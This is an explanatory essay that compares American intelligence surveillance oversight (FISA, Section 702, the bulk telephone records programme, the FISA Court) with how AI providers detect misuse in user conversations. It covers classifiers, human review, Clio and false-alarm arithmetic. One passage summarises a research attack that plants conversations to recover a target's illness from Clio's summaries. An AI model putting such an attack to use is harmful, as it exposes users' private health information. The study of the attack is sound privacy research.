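# Lessons from intelligence surveillance oversight for monitoring how AI systems are used

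## What signals intelligence oversight and AI usage monitoring have in common

AI usage monitoring means looking for misuse in what people ask AI systems to do. Providers, the companies that run AI models and offer them to users or developers, do most of it. They scan conversations with software, have staff read some of them, and report some users to the police. Governments have begun to require parts of this work.

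Intelligence agencies faced the same difficulties much earlier. Signals intelligence, which agencies gather by intercepting communications and other electronic signals, also lets a small number of readers see large stores of private messages. Since the 1970s, the United States has tried to control those readers with a secret court, binding rules on what agencies may keep and share, audits, and reports to Congress. Much of the record of these efforts, including their failures, is now public.

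### The abuses that led to oversight

For its first two decades, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence agency, had no statutory charter. Its General Counsel held that no statute limited its interception work and that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, did not cover intercepting Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence. A Senate select committee that Frank Church led in 1975 and 1976 made these positions public.

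The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes surveillance on a scale that is large even by present standards. Between 1953 and 1973 the CIA opened and photographed nearly 250,000 first-class letters and used them to build an index of almost 1.5 million names. FBI headquarters alone had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The FBI spent over 25 years investigating the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for Communist ties, although a report from the first year had found that the organisation tended to avoid them.

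Two NSA programmes, unknown to the public before the Church Committee's investigation, come closest to what an AI provider does today. The first was SHAMROCK. In August 1945 an Army forerunner of the NSA asked three telegraph companies for access to foreign governments' telegrams. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies agreed after being assured that the Attorney General would protect them from lawsuits. According to the Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the NSA had received copies of millions of telegrams by May 1975, and in the later years its analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month. The NSA never told the companies that it was analysing Americans' telegrams and passing them on, and the companies apparently never asked.

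In the other programme, analysts used watch lists of names and phrases to pick messages out of intercepted traffic. The early lists that included Americans had narrow purposes, such as tracking travel to Cuba and spotting threats to the President. Then in October 1967 the Army asked the NSA for signs of foreign influence on civil rights and antiwar groups. Over the next six years about 1,200 American names appeared on the resulting list, and the FBI supplied about 950 of them. The NSA gave the programme a charter and a code name, MINARET, in 1969. It sent out about 2,000 reports, and the Church Committee found no evidence in them of significant foreign support or control.

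Most of the intercepted messages were personal and innocuous, yet the NSA guarded them more closely than some of its most sensitive legitimate intelligence. It left off serial numbers, removed its own name as the source, and asked some recipients to destroy the material or return it within two weeks. The committee said the NSA did this because American citizens were involved.

A smaller episode shows how others can use a collector to get around their own legal limits. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau wanted to listen to callers arranging drug deals from public telephones in New York, but concluded that it could not legally tap the phones. So it turned to the NSA, which monitored the international links that carried the calls. The NSA gained access to calls between South America and cities all over the United States, whereas a tap would have covered only a few telephone booths.

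Programmes repeatedly widened in this way. One witness, who had coordinated a 1970 attempt to win approval for more illegal surveillance, told the Church Committee of the risk that agents would move from a youth with a bomb to one with a picket sign, and then to one with a bumper sticker supporting the opposing candidate. The investigations also produced little. The General Accounting Office estimated that of 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, 1.3 percent ended in prosecution and conviction, and about 2 percent gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. Those investigations relied far more on informants than on wiretaps, so the figures do not measure signals intelligence, but they give some idea of what to expect when an organisation looks for rare offenders in a mostly law-abiding population.

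### From the Church Committee to FISA

Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Act generally requires the government to show a judge probable cause that a surveillance target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the telephone line or account in question. It created the FISA Court to hear these applications. The court had seven federal judges at first and now has eleven. It sits in secret and usually hears only from the government. A 1980 law also required the agencies to report all their intelligence activities to Congress, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's account of the committee's legacy.

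FISA was meant to improve intelligence as well as protect constitutional rights, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1984). The agencies had their own reasons to want the law. Officials faced a growing prospect of personal lawsuits, and telephone companies had become unsure whether they could lawfully help. Between 1976 and the Act's passage, surveillance of US persons (chiefly citizens and permanent residents) had nearly stopped. The Act's oversight gave the agencies legal certainty, which they used to conduct more surveillance. The FISA court's approvals for all kinds of target rose from 319 in 1980 to 549 in 1983.

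### How Section 702 works

The 1978 model requires a separate court order for each target. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised some collection outside it. Congress later authorised this kind of surveillance by law, first temporarily in 2007 and then in 2008 through Section 702 of FISA, which covers foreigners abroad and requires no individual warrants. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire.

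Suppose the NSA wants the emails of a broker abroad who buys parts for another country's missiles, and the broker corresponds with a sales manager in Ohio.

Long before anyone considers the broker, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, send the FISA Court annual certifications that name categories of intelligence. The four current categories are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking. They also send three sets of rules, for choosing targets, for searching what the agencies have collected, and for limiting what the agencies keep and share (known as minimization procedures). Without ever seeing the broker's name, the court decides whether the certifications and rules satisfy FISA and the Fourth Amendment, taking past violations into account. Its approval lasts up to a year.

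An NSA analyst then proposes him as a target. The analyst has to conclude that the broker is not a US person, is probably outside the United States, and can be expected to have information in one of the approved categories. Nobody has to suspect him of a crime. The government then orders the American company that runs his email account to hand over his messages. There were 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

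When the government collects the broker's emails, it also gets the sales manager's emails to him. This is incidental collection, the gathering of a protected person's communications because that person was in contact with a target. It doesn't include her emails to other people. According to the government's own guide, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, the agencies have been unable to devise an accurate estimate of how many Americans are in her position.

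The messages are now in a database that only trained analysts can see, and after a set period the agencies must delete whatever they have not yet assessed. The FBI gets only the part that relates to its national security investigations, which covered about 3 percent of targets in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). If an analyst searches the database for the sales manager's email address, that is a query, meaning a search of communications the government already holds. The analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose, a specific factual reason to expect a result, and a search term narrow enough to leave out unrelated material. Extra rules apply because the sales manager is a US person.

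When an analyst's report mentions a U.S. person, it normally replaces the name with the generic label "a U.S. person", a practice called masking. A reader can ask for the name, but gets it only after showing a need to know.

Different bodies watch different steps:

| Step | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Yearly certification | The FISA Court, which must also hear from at least one outside adviser |
| Choice of target | Three NSA analysts beforehand; the Justice Department afterwards, for every decision |
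| Order to a company | The FISA Court, if the company objects |
| Queries about US persons | Supervisors or lawyers beforehand at the FBI, lawyers and compliance staff for content searches at the NSA; the Justice Department afterwards |
| Sharing of US persons' information | The Justice Department and the ODNI, in reviews at least every two months |
| The programme as a whole | Congress, inspectors general, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency |

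### The problem both fields share

In both fields, a few people can read the private communications of very many others, most of whom have done nothing wrong. An AI provider that scans all its traffic uses the content to decide who deserves a closer look. In this respect, AI usage monitoring is more like the programmes of the 1960s, when NSA analysts did roughly the same with a stream of telegrams and a watch list, than like Section 702, under which surveillance begins with a particular person.

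The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded unanimously in 2014 that Section 702 would be a poor tool for suppressing domestic dissent, because the law rules out comprehensive monitoring of any US person. That argument depends on the database being incomplete, so it does not apply to an AI provider that keeps its users' conversations and therefore has each user's full history with its system. Those users depend entirely on the rules about who may look at their conversations and on whether anyone enforces them.

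Intelligence agencies and organisations that monitor AI use both have a sound reason to hide their methods, because a spy who learns which accounts the NSA watches will change accounts, and a user who learns which phrases set off an alarm will choose other phrases. But the NSA kept its MINARET programme secret partly because it was embarrassing, and outsiders could not have distinguished this from legitimate secrecy. Publishing everything would defeat the purpose of monitoring, so the American system lets selected outsiders, such as judges and congressional committees, review secret material.

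Secrecy also means that the people affected rarely find out. The Church Committee thought this set intelligence abuses apart from earlier excesses such as the Palmer Raids of 1920, when the government seized thousands of immigrants it considered radical. Those people knew what was happening to them and could go to court. The ODNI reports that in 2025 the government gave notice in six criminal proceedings that it meant to use certain FISA information. Very few people learn of surveillance this way, though the figure isn't a notification rate, since most surveillance targets live abroad and will never stand trial in the United States. Similarly, AI users will usually hear nothing if an employee of the provider reads their conversation and judges it harmless, although they at least know that something happened if the provider closes their account.

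### Where providers and agencies differ

The most obvious difference is that an AI provider is a party to the conversation. Users address their words to the provider's system, which has to process them to answer, whereas the NSA was not a party to any of the telegrams it copied. This weakens the comparison for how data is acquired, but much less for later decisions about which staff may read a conversation, how long to keep it and whom to tell. Intelligence rules on storage, queries and sharing therefore carry over more easily than rules on interception.

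In some ways, an AI provider is more like a telegraph company than an intelligence agency. The three companies in Project SHAMROCK were private businesses that had a good reason to hold their customers' messages. The harm came when they gave the government access to those messages on informal assurances and did not ask what happened to them.

Users also accept a provider's terms of service and can switch to a competitor, while a person under surveillance has agreed to nothing. This difference supports looser rules for providers, but how strongly depends on what users know. A provider can disclose in its terms that employees may review conversations without telling a user that an employee has read hers, or how often reviewers make mistakes. Users who don't know these things can't consider them when deciding whether to leave.

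Intelligence agencies also have more power over people than AI providers do. A provider can refuse service, while an agency belongs to a government that can compel companies to cooperate and put people in prison. Section 702 intelligence has contributed to arrests and military action abroad. Because the stakes are lower, a provider can reasonably ask for lighter procedures when all it does is close an account. That argument is much weaker when the provider reports the user to the police, because the state can then use its powers on the basis of a private company's judgement.

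The Fourth Amendment does not bind an AI provider unless it acts for the state, so a provider needs no warrant to read what its customers send it. This is where the legal comparison with signals intelligence is weakest, but it is also a policy reason for oversight. The FISA Court must find every year that the Section 702 rules meet the constitutional standard. No such review applies to a provider's internal rules, which it can change when it likes.

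Finally, intelligence agencies, unlike AI providers, have overseers established by law, and this seems the strongest reason to look at the intelligence record at all. The overseers are far from perfect. Margulies (2021), in *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*, argues that the FBI has repeatedly captured the Justice Department officials who are supposed to restrain it, because it holds the information they need. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, complained in testimony to Congress that the FISA Court still hears only from the government in too many cases. The oversight board had too few members for a vote when its 2026 report came out, so the report carries only the authority of its staff. Still, the court and the board could both document widespread improper searches by the FBI because they had a legal right to information about what it had done. Outsiders have no comparable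 right to see what an AI provider's reviewers search for and read.

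## Choosing whose conversations to examine

An investigator looking for a few offenders in a large body of communications can start with a suspect and work outwards, or run the same test on everyone and look more closely at the people it flags. Surveillance under Section 702 uses the first approach, and AI providers mostly use the second. From 2006 to 2015, the NSA ran a programme that combined the two, collecting records on nearly everyone but searching them only by starting from suspects and working outwards.

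### The bulk telephone records programme

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law that Congress passed after September 11, let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the FISA Court accepted that almost everybody's call records could count as relevant. It ordered certain telephone companies to hand over nearly all their call records, and renewed the order roughly every ninety days. The records included the two numbers, the time and the length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. Most Americans first heard of the programme in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked.

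The rules required NSA analysts to start every search of the phone records from a "seed", a telephone number for which one of 22 designated NSA officials had found a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. That standard is lower than probable cause, but it requires the official to be able to state the facts behind the suspicion. Until 2014, no judge normally checked individual seeds. In 2009, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court learned that the NSA had been breaking the seed rule on a large scale.

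The analyst moved outwards from the seed by contact chaining. The first "hop" took in every number that had been in contact with the seed, the second took in the contacts of those numbers, and the rules allowed a third. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) calculated in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) that if each number has 75 new contacts, the first hop reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third more than 420,000. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012, so at that rate a year of searches could reach over 120 million numbers if the chains never overlapped.

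Evidence that met the suspicion standard therefore revealed a good deal about the person at the start of a chain of contacts but almost nothing about the people at the end. For example, the third hop from a suspect includes anyone who uses the same dentist as one of the suspect's colleagues.

### What the programme achieved

PCLOB's members had access to classified briefings and documents, and they reviewed the cases that the government thought best showed the programme's value. They found none involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, a man in San Diego who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might well have found him without the programme.

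The government began its defence by citing a failure before September 11. Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the hijackers, had called a safe house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA had intercepted the calls without realising that they came from inside the United States. Officials argued that a database of domestic call records would have closed this gap. They also valued its speed, because analysts could follow a chain of contacts across several companies and years without going to each company separately. When a threat appeared abroad, a search that found no American contacts also gave them some "peace of mind".

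PCLOB's majority was not persuaded and recommended ending the programme. The government already had the Yemeni number and could have sought its call records individually, and the agencies' larger failure was not sharing what they knew about al-Mihdhar. The majority also doubted that the public should accept the collection of everyone's records for the sake of peace of mind in cases where there was no threat to the country.

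Two of the five members dissented. Rachel Brand argued that a preventive programme is a kind of insurance whose value may not be clear until the next large plot, so a few years without a success prove little. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought the majority measured success too narrowly. She argued that a tool is useful if it helps investigators decide whom to ignore, and that it may even protect privacy. Brand is right that seven years is a short record for such rare events, but her argument would defend any programme, however poor its results. Cook's claim is easier to test, because an agency can count the leads it dropped and estimate the resources it would have needed to pursue them.

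Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Under the replacement, the telephone companies kept the records, and the government needed the FISA Court's approval for each search term, under the same suspicion standard. It could then obtain the records of the term's contacts and, according to a later PCLOB review, a "second set" based on the first, making two hops. This narrower version did little better. It cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, two of which contained information the FBI did not already have. In 2018 the NSA began deleting three years of records because companies had sent it data it had no authority to receive. It shut the programme down in 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020.

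In the same year as its telephone report, the same board judged Section 702 valuable and counted about 30 cases in which the surveillance had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot. The two programmes differ in more than how they select people, because Section 702 yields the content of messages and covers foreigners abroad. Comparing them therefore doesn't establish that starting from a suspect works and collecting everything does not. The safer lesson is that holding nearly everyone's records added very little to what investigators could get by asking for particular ones.

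### How AI providers select conversations

The NSA could see from a telephone company's records who was talking to whom, but an AI provider has a record of what each user wrote and can check all of it. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) describes how OpenAI does this.

OpenAI first screens use with automated detectors. Some are simple, such as blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Others are classifiers, models that sort content into categories such as threats or fraud. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, which can analyze harder cases at more length. The detectors check account activity as well as what users write.

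When a detector flags a passage, trained staff read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time, because a worrying signal may not show what the user meant. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and some of those reach the police.

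According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several classifiers at once, each a version of its Claude model used to detect a particular kind of harm. If a classifier detects a likely request for spam or malware, the system can add instructions during the conversation that steer Claude's answer, or in a narrow set of cases stop the answer altogether. Anthropic can later warn the user or close the account.

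Some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange, so Anthropic also has models summarise individual interactions and then analyse an account's summaries together. Its threat intelligence staff work more like traditional investigators, taking leads from outside sources such as hacker forums and industry reports and looking for matching activity on Anthropic's systems. A provider that scans everyone thus also ends up with suspects, whom it treats differently. For example, *Our Approach to User Safety* describes more sensitive filters that Anthropic may temporarily apply to users who repeatedly break its rules.

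Who reads the flagged material depends partly on the customer. Some businesses had an arrangement with Anthropic, called zero data retention, under which it stored none of their prompts or outputs. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring these businesses to accept limited storage if they wanted to use its most capable models. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), Anthropic promises them that by default no employee can read their conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read them, for instance after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

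Many regulated businesses still found this hard to accept. In September Anthropic announced an alternative, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic's software still looks for patterns across sessions and accounts, but the data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer's staff review whatever the software flags. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. Leaving review to the customer should work well against stolen passwords and rogue employees, which the customer has good reason to stop, but it offers less protection if the customer's management is responsible for the misuse.

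Appeals give outsiders some limited evidence of how accurate these pipelines are. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Reversals equaled about 10.6 percent of appeals, up from about 3.3 percent in the previous six months, when there were 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Not all bans are for dangerous conversations, since Anthropic also bans people who sign up from countries it does not serve.

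The error rate is hard to estimate from these numbers. If only the users who won their appeals were innocent, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts. If users who never appealed were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. Innocent users are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests a total below 1.2 million, but the published figures don't show how far below.

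### Clio and the study of usage in aggregate

Detectors mostly find the kinds of misuse they were built to find. To learn what else is going on, a provider could have staff read conversations at random, or have a model read them and report only general patterns. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built a system of the second kind at Anthropic and describe it in *Clio*.

Clio starts with a large sample of conversations. A small model reads each one and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. A larger model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy so an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy. It also discards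 groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any group whose description contains private information. The researchers estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, whose subjects they knew in advance. Clio put 94 percent of them in the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with the 5 percent expected from random guessing. Its accuracy was 84 percent on a second invented set about harmful subjects. The researchers think part of the drop came from Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which also made the test conversations worse.

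A privacy audit followed 5,000 real conversations through the system. About 10 percent of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. That share fell to about 1.5 percent after the first summary, and the audit found no such information in the group descriptions that analysts see. A model made these judgements, though it had correctly classified 98 percent of 1,237 test examples.

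Those privacy results apply to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts this way, which were producing keywords to game search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts stood out because so many of them asked for the same thing. Staff reviewed the accounts before removing them, and Anthropic says it does not ban anyone automatically based on a Clio group.

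Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. They had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in one group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. But Clio works by finding many similar conversations, so it would not pick out a lone user planning an attack. The researchers acknowledge that it is no use for finding a single extreme case.

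Other providers have since built comparable systems, and researchers have used them to study education, work and health. Anthropic renamed its system Anthropic Insights and, in 2026, let outside teams design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes projects from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. The teams saw only group descriptions and totals. When a study finds misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its enforcement staff, so research on ordinary use can also give them leads.

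Such leads need care because the descriptions can overstate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the system's instructions favour naming harms clearly. Legal guidance, for example, can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". The company advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, and notes that the original accuracy figures covered only conversation topics, not judgements about behaviour or emotion.

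In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) also attacked Clio's privacy protections. They ran a local copy of Clio on a mix of invented medical conversations and real public ones, and planted conversations of their own among them. Knowing only a target's age, sex and one symptom, they could recover the target's illness from the published summaries in up to 65 percent of cases, and when they named an illness they were almost never wrong. Fewer targets were vulnerable when the pool of conversations was large.

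Anthropic had meanwhile given a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the data it was about to release, and the team could not identify anyone. The company considers planting conversations impractical because an attacker would not know in advance which weeks a study would sample, and few planted conversations would end up in the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people close to a study might know the weeks, and that some attackers already send AI systems huge numbers of conversations. The two tests do not contradict each other, since the Imperial team worked only from the finished data. The difficulty of a planted attack protects users, but such attacks could become easier. At least one rival system offers a mathematical privacy guarantee, which would not depend on that difficulty.

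### Why most alarms about rare crimes are false

Even an excellent detector does badly when its target is very rare. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a provider has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. Its detector catches 90 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Human reviewers then uphold 90 percent of the correct flags and clear 99 percent of the false ones.

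| Stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| After the detector | 900 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.09% |
| After human review | 810 | about 10,000 | about 7.5% |

Staff have looked through the conversations of about a million innocent people, and about 10,000 of them remain under suspicion. The process has also missed 190 of the 1,000 real planners.

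Each stage multiplies the odds that a case is real by the share of real cases it lets through divided by the share of false ones it lets through. This factor is 900 for the detector (90 percent over 0.1 percent) and 90 for the reviewers (90 percent over 1 percent). Together the stages multiply the odds by 81,000, which raises them from about one in a million to about 1 to 12. The combined factor would have to be about twelve times larger for a remaining case to be more likely real than not.

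The 99 percent clearance rate in the example is generous, because the detector has already set aside the easy cases and sent reviewers the ones that look alarming. A thriller writer's notes may look alarming to a reviewer for the same reason that the detector flagged them. The example also leaves out how false flags accumulate over time. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of users every month, the provider has about 12 million false flags in a year.

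A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the flagged cases real, but it misses more planners. Suppose the detector now catches only 60 percent of planners but wrongly flags 0.01 percent of other users. After the same human review, 540 true cases and about 1,000 false ones remain, so about 35 percent are real. Staff look at about 900,000 fewer innocent people, and the provider misses another 270 planners. The better setting depends on what happens to the people who remain flagged after review. If the provider only steers the model's next answer, a false alarm does the user very little harm and a low threshold makes sense. Closing an account calls for more certainty, and sending the police to someone's door calls for much more.

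How often a flag is correct also depends on how common the misuse is. If one user in a hundred were sending spam, about 90 percent of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct, even before human review. A provider can therefore be right about most of the users it flags and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags for planning violence. This is a good reason to publish error rates separately for each kind of misuse.

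Starting from suspicion improves the odds in the same way. If one user in a thousand in a group were planning violence, about 99 percent of the cases left by the detector and reviewers in the table would be real. Contact chaining and Anthropic's more sensitive filters for repeat offenders both rely on this effect. It works only if the group contains a higher share of offenders than the general population, which may be true of a suspect's direct contacts but is hard to believe of 420,000 numbers three hops away. It also doesn't help find people who have never drawn attention before, which is why providers scan everyone.

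A provider cannot get any of these figures by counting flags or bans, because those counts rise both when misuse rises and when a detector gets worse. It can estimate how many flags are false by having a second team recheck a random sample. Missed cases are much harder to measure. In the example, 100 planners remain among almost a billion unflagged users, so a check of a million randomly chosen unflagged users would probably find none. The provider would have to plant realistic test conversations to see whether its systems caught them, and look back through its records whenever it learned that a user had committed an attack.

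Even a correct alert may make no difference to an investigation. PCLOB judged the telephone programme by a stricter test than accuracy, asking whether investigators learned something important that they would not have learned otherwise. A provider could apply the same test to its reports about users, but it would need to know what the police already knew about each user and what the police did after receiving the report.

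## Approval by an independent court

An AI provider decides for itself which kinds of misuse to look for, how sensitive its detectors should be and when an employee may read a conversation. Since 1978, American intelligence agencies have had to submit some of the equivalent decisions to a judge on the FISA Court. The Chief Justice selects the court's members from among ordinary federal judges for seven-year terms, and they take week-long turns on duty in Washington.

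### What the judges decide

The court has traditionally issued individual surveillance orders. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause (roughly, a fair likelihood on the known facts) that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Those terms are broad for foreigners, but Goitein explains that for a US person they require potential involvement in crimes such as espionage, sabotage or terrorism.

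Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the procedure in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The government normally sends a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff reads it, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that points out any weaknesses. The judge forms a preliminary view, and the staff pass it on to the government, which can add facts, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, keep the request unchanged or drop it. The government files a final application only after this exchange. If the judge holds a hearing, the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application attends with a witness from the agency, but nobody attends on behalf of the target.

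Under Section 702, the judge reviews a year's rules at once instead of individual targets. The government sends a draft about a month before the final filing, and several staff lawyers examine it. When Walton wrote, the judge had 30 days from the final filing to rule and had to explain any approval in a written opinion. A judge who finds the rules defective can order the government to correct them within 30 days or stop the surveillance.

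The difference in scale shows why Congress set up two systems. In 2025 the government had individual orders for electronic surveillance of between 500 and 999 people, while Section 702 had almost 350,000 targets. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that court orders issued before Section 702 lapsed let the agencies continue this surveillance until March 17, 2027. If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need an individual order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service. The court received 257 proposals for individual orders in 2025, so it could handle only a small fraction of the current targets.

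### Is the court a rubber stamp?

The Department of Justice reported that the government made 1,588 applications for electronic surveillance in 2013 and that the court denied none of them, even in part. Critics have long cited figures like these as proof that the judges approve whatever they receive.

Walton replied that such statistics count only final applications, after the government has already fixed or withdrawn the requests that a judge was going to refuse. His staff tracked all matters submitted between July and September 2013 and found that the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of them, to the information the government provided or to the powers it received. He admitted that it can be a judgement call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. He also pointed out that ordinary judges approve an even higher share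 of wiretap requests in criminal cases, having turned down five of 13,593 from 2008 to 2012.

People drew very different conclusions from Walton's letter. Brenner (2013), in *The Data on FISA Warrants*, wrote that the court "bounces a quarter" of applications. That is an overstatement, because the 24.4 percent includes cases where the government got what it wanted after supplying more information. CIO quoted Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, who thought the figure was "practically useless" unless we know how hard the court was pushing the government. Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that the letter could also support a charge that the court was too close to the government, because Walton mentioned that court staff may meet government lawyers two or three times a week. He added that in quieter periods they might meet only once or twice a month.

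The federal courts' administrative office now publishes its own statistics, which are based on proposed applications rather than final ones. Department of Justice (2026) gives figures for 2025 using both methods. The court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance and modified eight of the orders, or about 3 percent. Of the 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches, it granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely, so it changed or refused about 39 percent.

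The judges sometimes refuse requests on legal grounds. In January 2025 the court rejected a surveillance technique because the proposed use did not meet the requirements of FISA. ODNI (2025) disclosed this when it released a redacted opinion six months later.

I would be wrong, then, to call the court a rubber stamp in the literal sense.

The judges read the applications and often change them, but a modification rate only measures how they respond to what the government submits. Even a careful judge who can spot a weak argument has little chance of noticing an omitted fact.

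### When the court is misinformed

When the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first approved the bulk collection of telephone records in May 2006, the NSA already had an "alert list" of telephone numbers that interested its counterterrorism staff. According to the court, the NSA then adapted the list so that a computer compared it with new call records as they arrived and notified staff of any match. Analysts could investigate a match further only if the number had met the court's standard of reasonable, articulable suspicion.

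The comparison was already a search, and only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009 had met the standard. The NSA explained that some of its staff thought the court's rule covered only the stored archive of call records, not incoming records. Judge Walton, who was handling the case, found that this explanation strained credulity.

The judges had kept renewing the programme without learning any of this, most recently on December 11, 2008. The NSA's reports to them had described the alert list inaccurately. The problem came out after Justice Department lawyers discussed the list during a briefing at the NSA on January 9, 2009 (Department of Justice, 2009). The department notified the court six days later. Walton then demanded the name of everyone in the executive branch who had known that the list included unapproved numbers.

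His order of March 2, 2009 criticised the searches and what Lawfare, a website on national security law, summarised as repeated misrepresentations to the court. He concluded that the suspicion rule had "never functioned effectively", but he let the NSA keep collecting the records. For the next six months, the NSA needed the court's permission for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies. After that, it could again approve numbers itself.

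In *Reimagining Surveillance Law*, Berman argues that the court has been reluctant to respond aggressively to violations and has repeatedly let troubled programmes continue while the government works out a remedy. Deciding whether to halt a programme is difficult for a judge because the agency that broke the rules is also the main source of information on how dangerous it would be to stop.

The Carter Page case shows that the same weakness affects individual orders, where the judge looks at one person's circumstances. Page had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Between October 2016 and June 2017 the FBI obtained an order to monitor him as a suspected Russian agent and renewed it three times, each time before a different judge. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications.

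The FBI presented Page's past meetings with Russian intelligence officers as suspicious. It omitted that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency from 2008 to 2013 and had informed that agency about some of those meetings, although the agency had told the FBI this. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted the reports on important points, but the later applications did not mention the contradictions. Before the final renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

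The Inspector General found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had misled the court on purpose, though he considered their explanations unsatisfactory. The Justice Department eventually conceded that at least the last two applications had not established probable cause. A later audit found errors in other FISA applications.

All four Page applications count as approvals in the court's statistics. Margulies puts much of the blame on senior Justice Department lawyers, who signed off on the request after FBI leaders stressed that the Bureau had better information. The court depends on those lawyers to challenge the FBI before an application reaches a judge, and it has no investigators of its own to do so.

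### Outside advisers

In the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, Congress tried to give the judges a second point of view. The court now keeps a panel of security-cleared outsiders, known as amici curiae ("friends of the court"), and should appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. An amicus gives the court arguments or technical advice but does not represent the surveillance target.

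The change addressed a failure by the FISA Court, which had approved the telephone records programme for seven years before any of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why the law allowed it. Goitein notes that three regular federal courts, which heard from both sides, later ruled the programme unlawful.

Amici have had some influence. In 2018, for example, they argued against the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data, and the court found the rules deficient. But the court decides when to appoint them. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2022) identifies three important proceedings in which the court appointed none, including the 2016–2017 review of Section 702.

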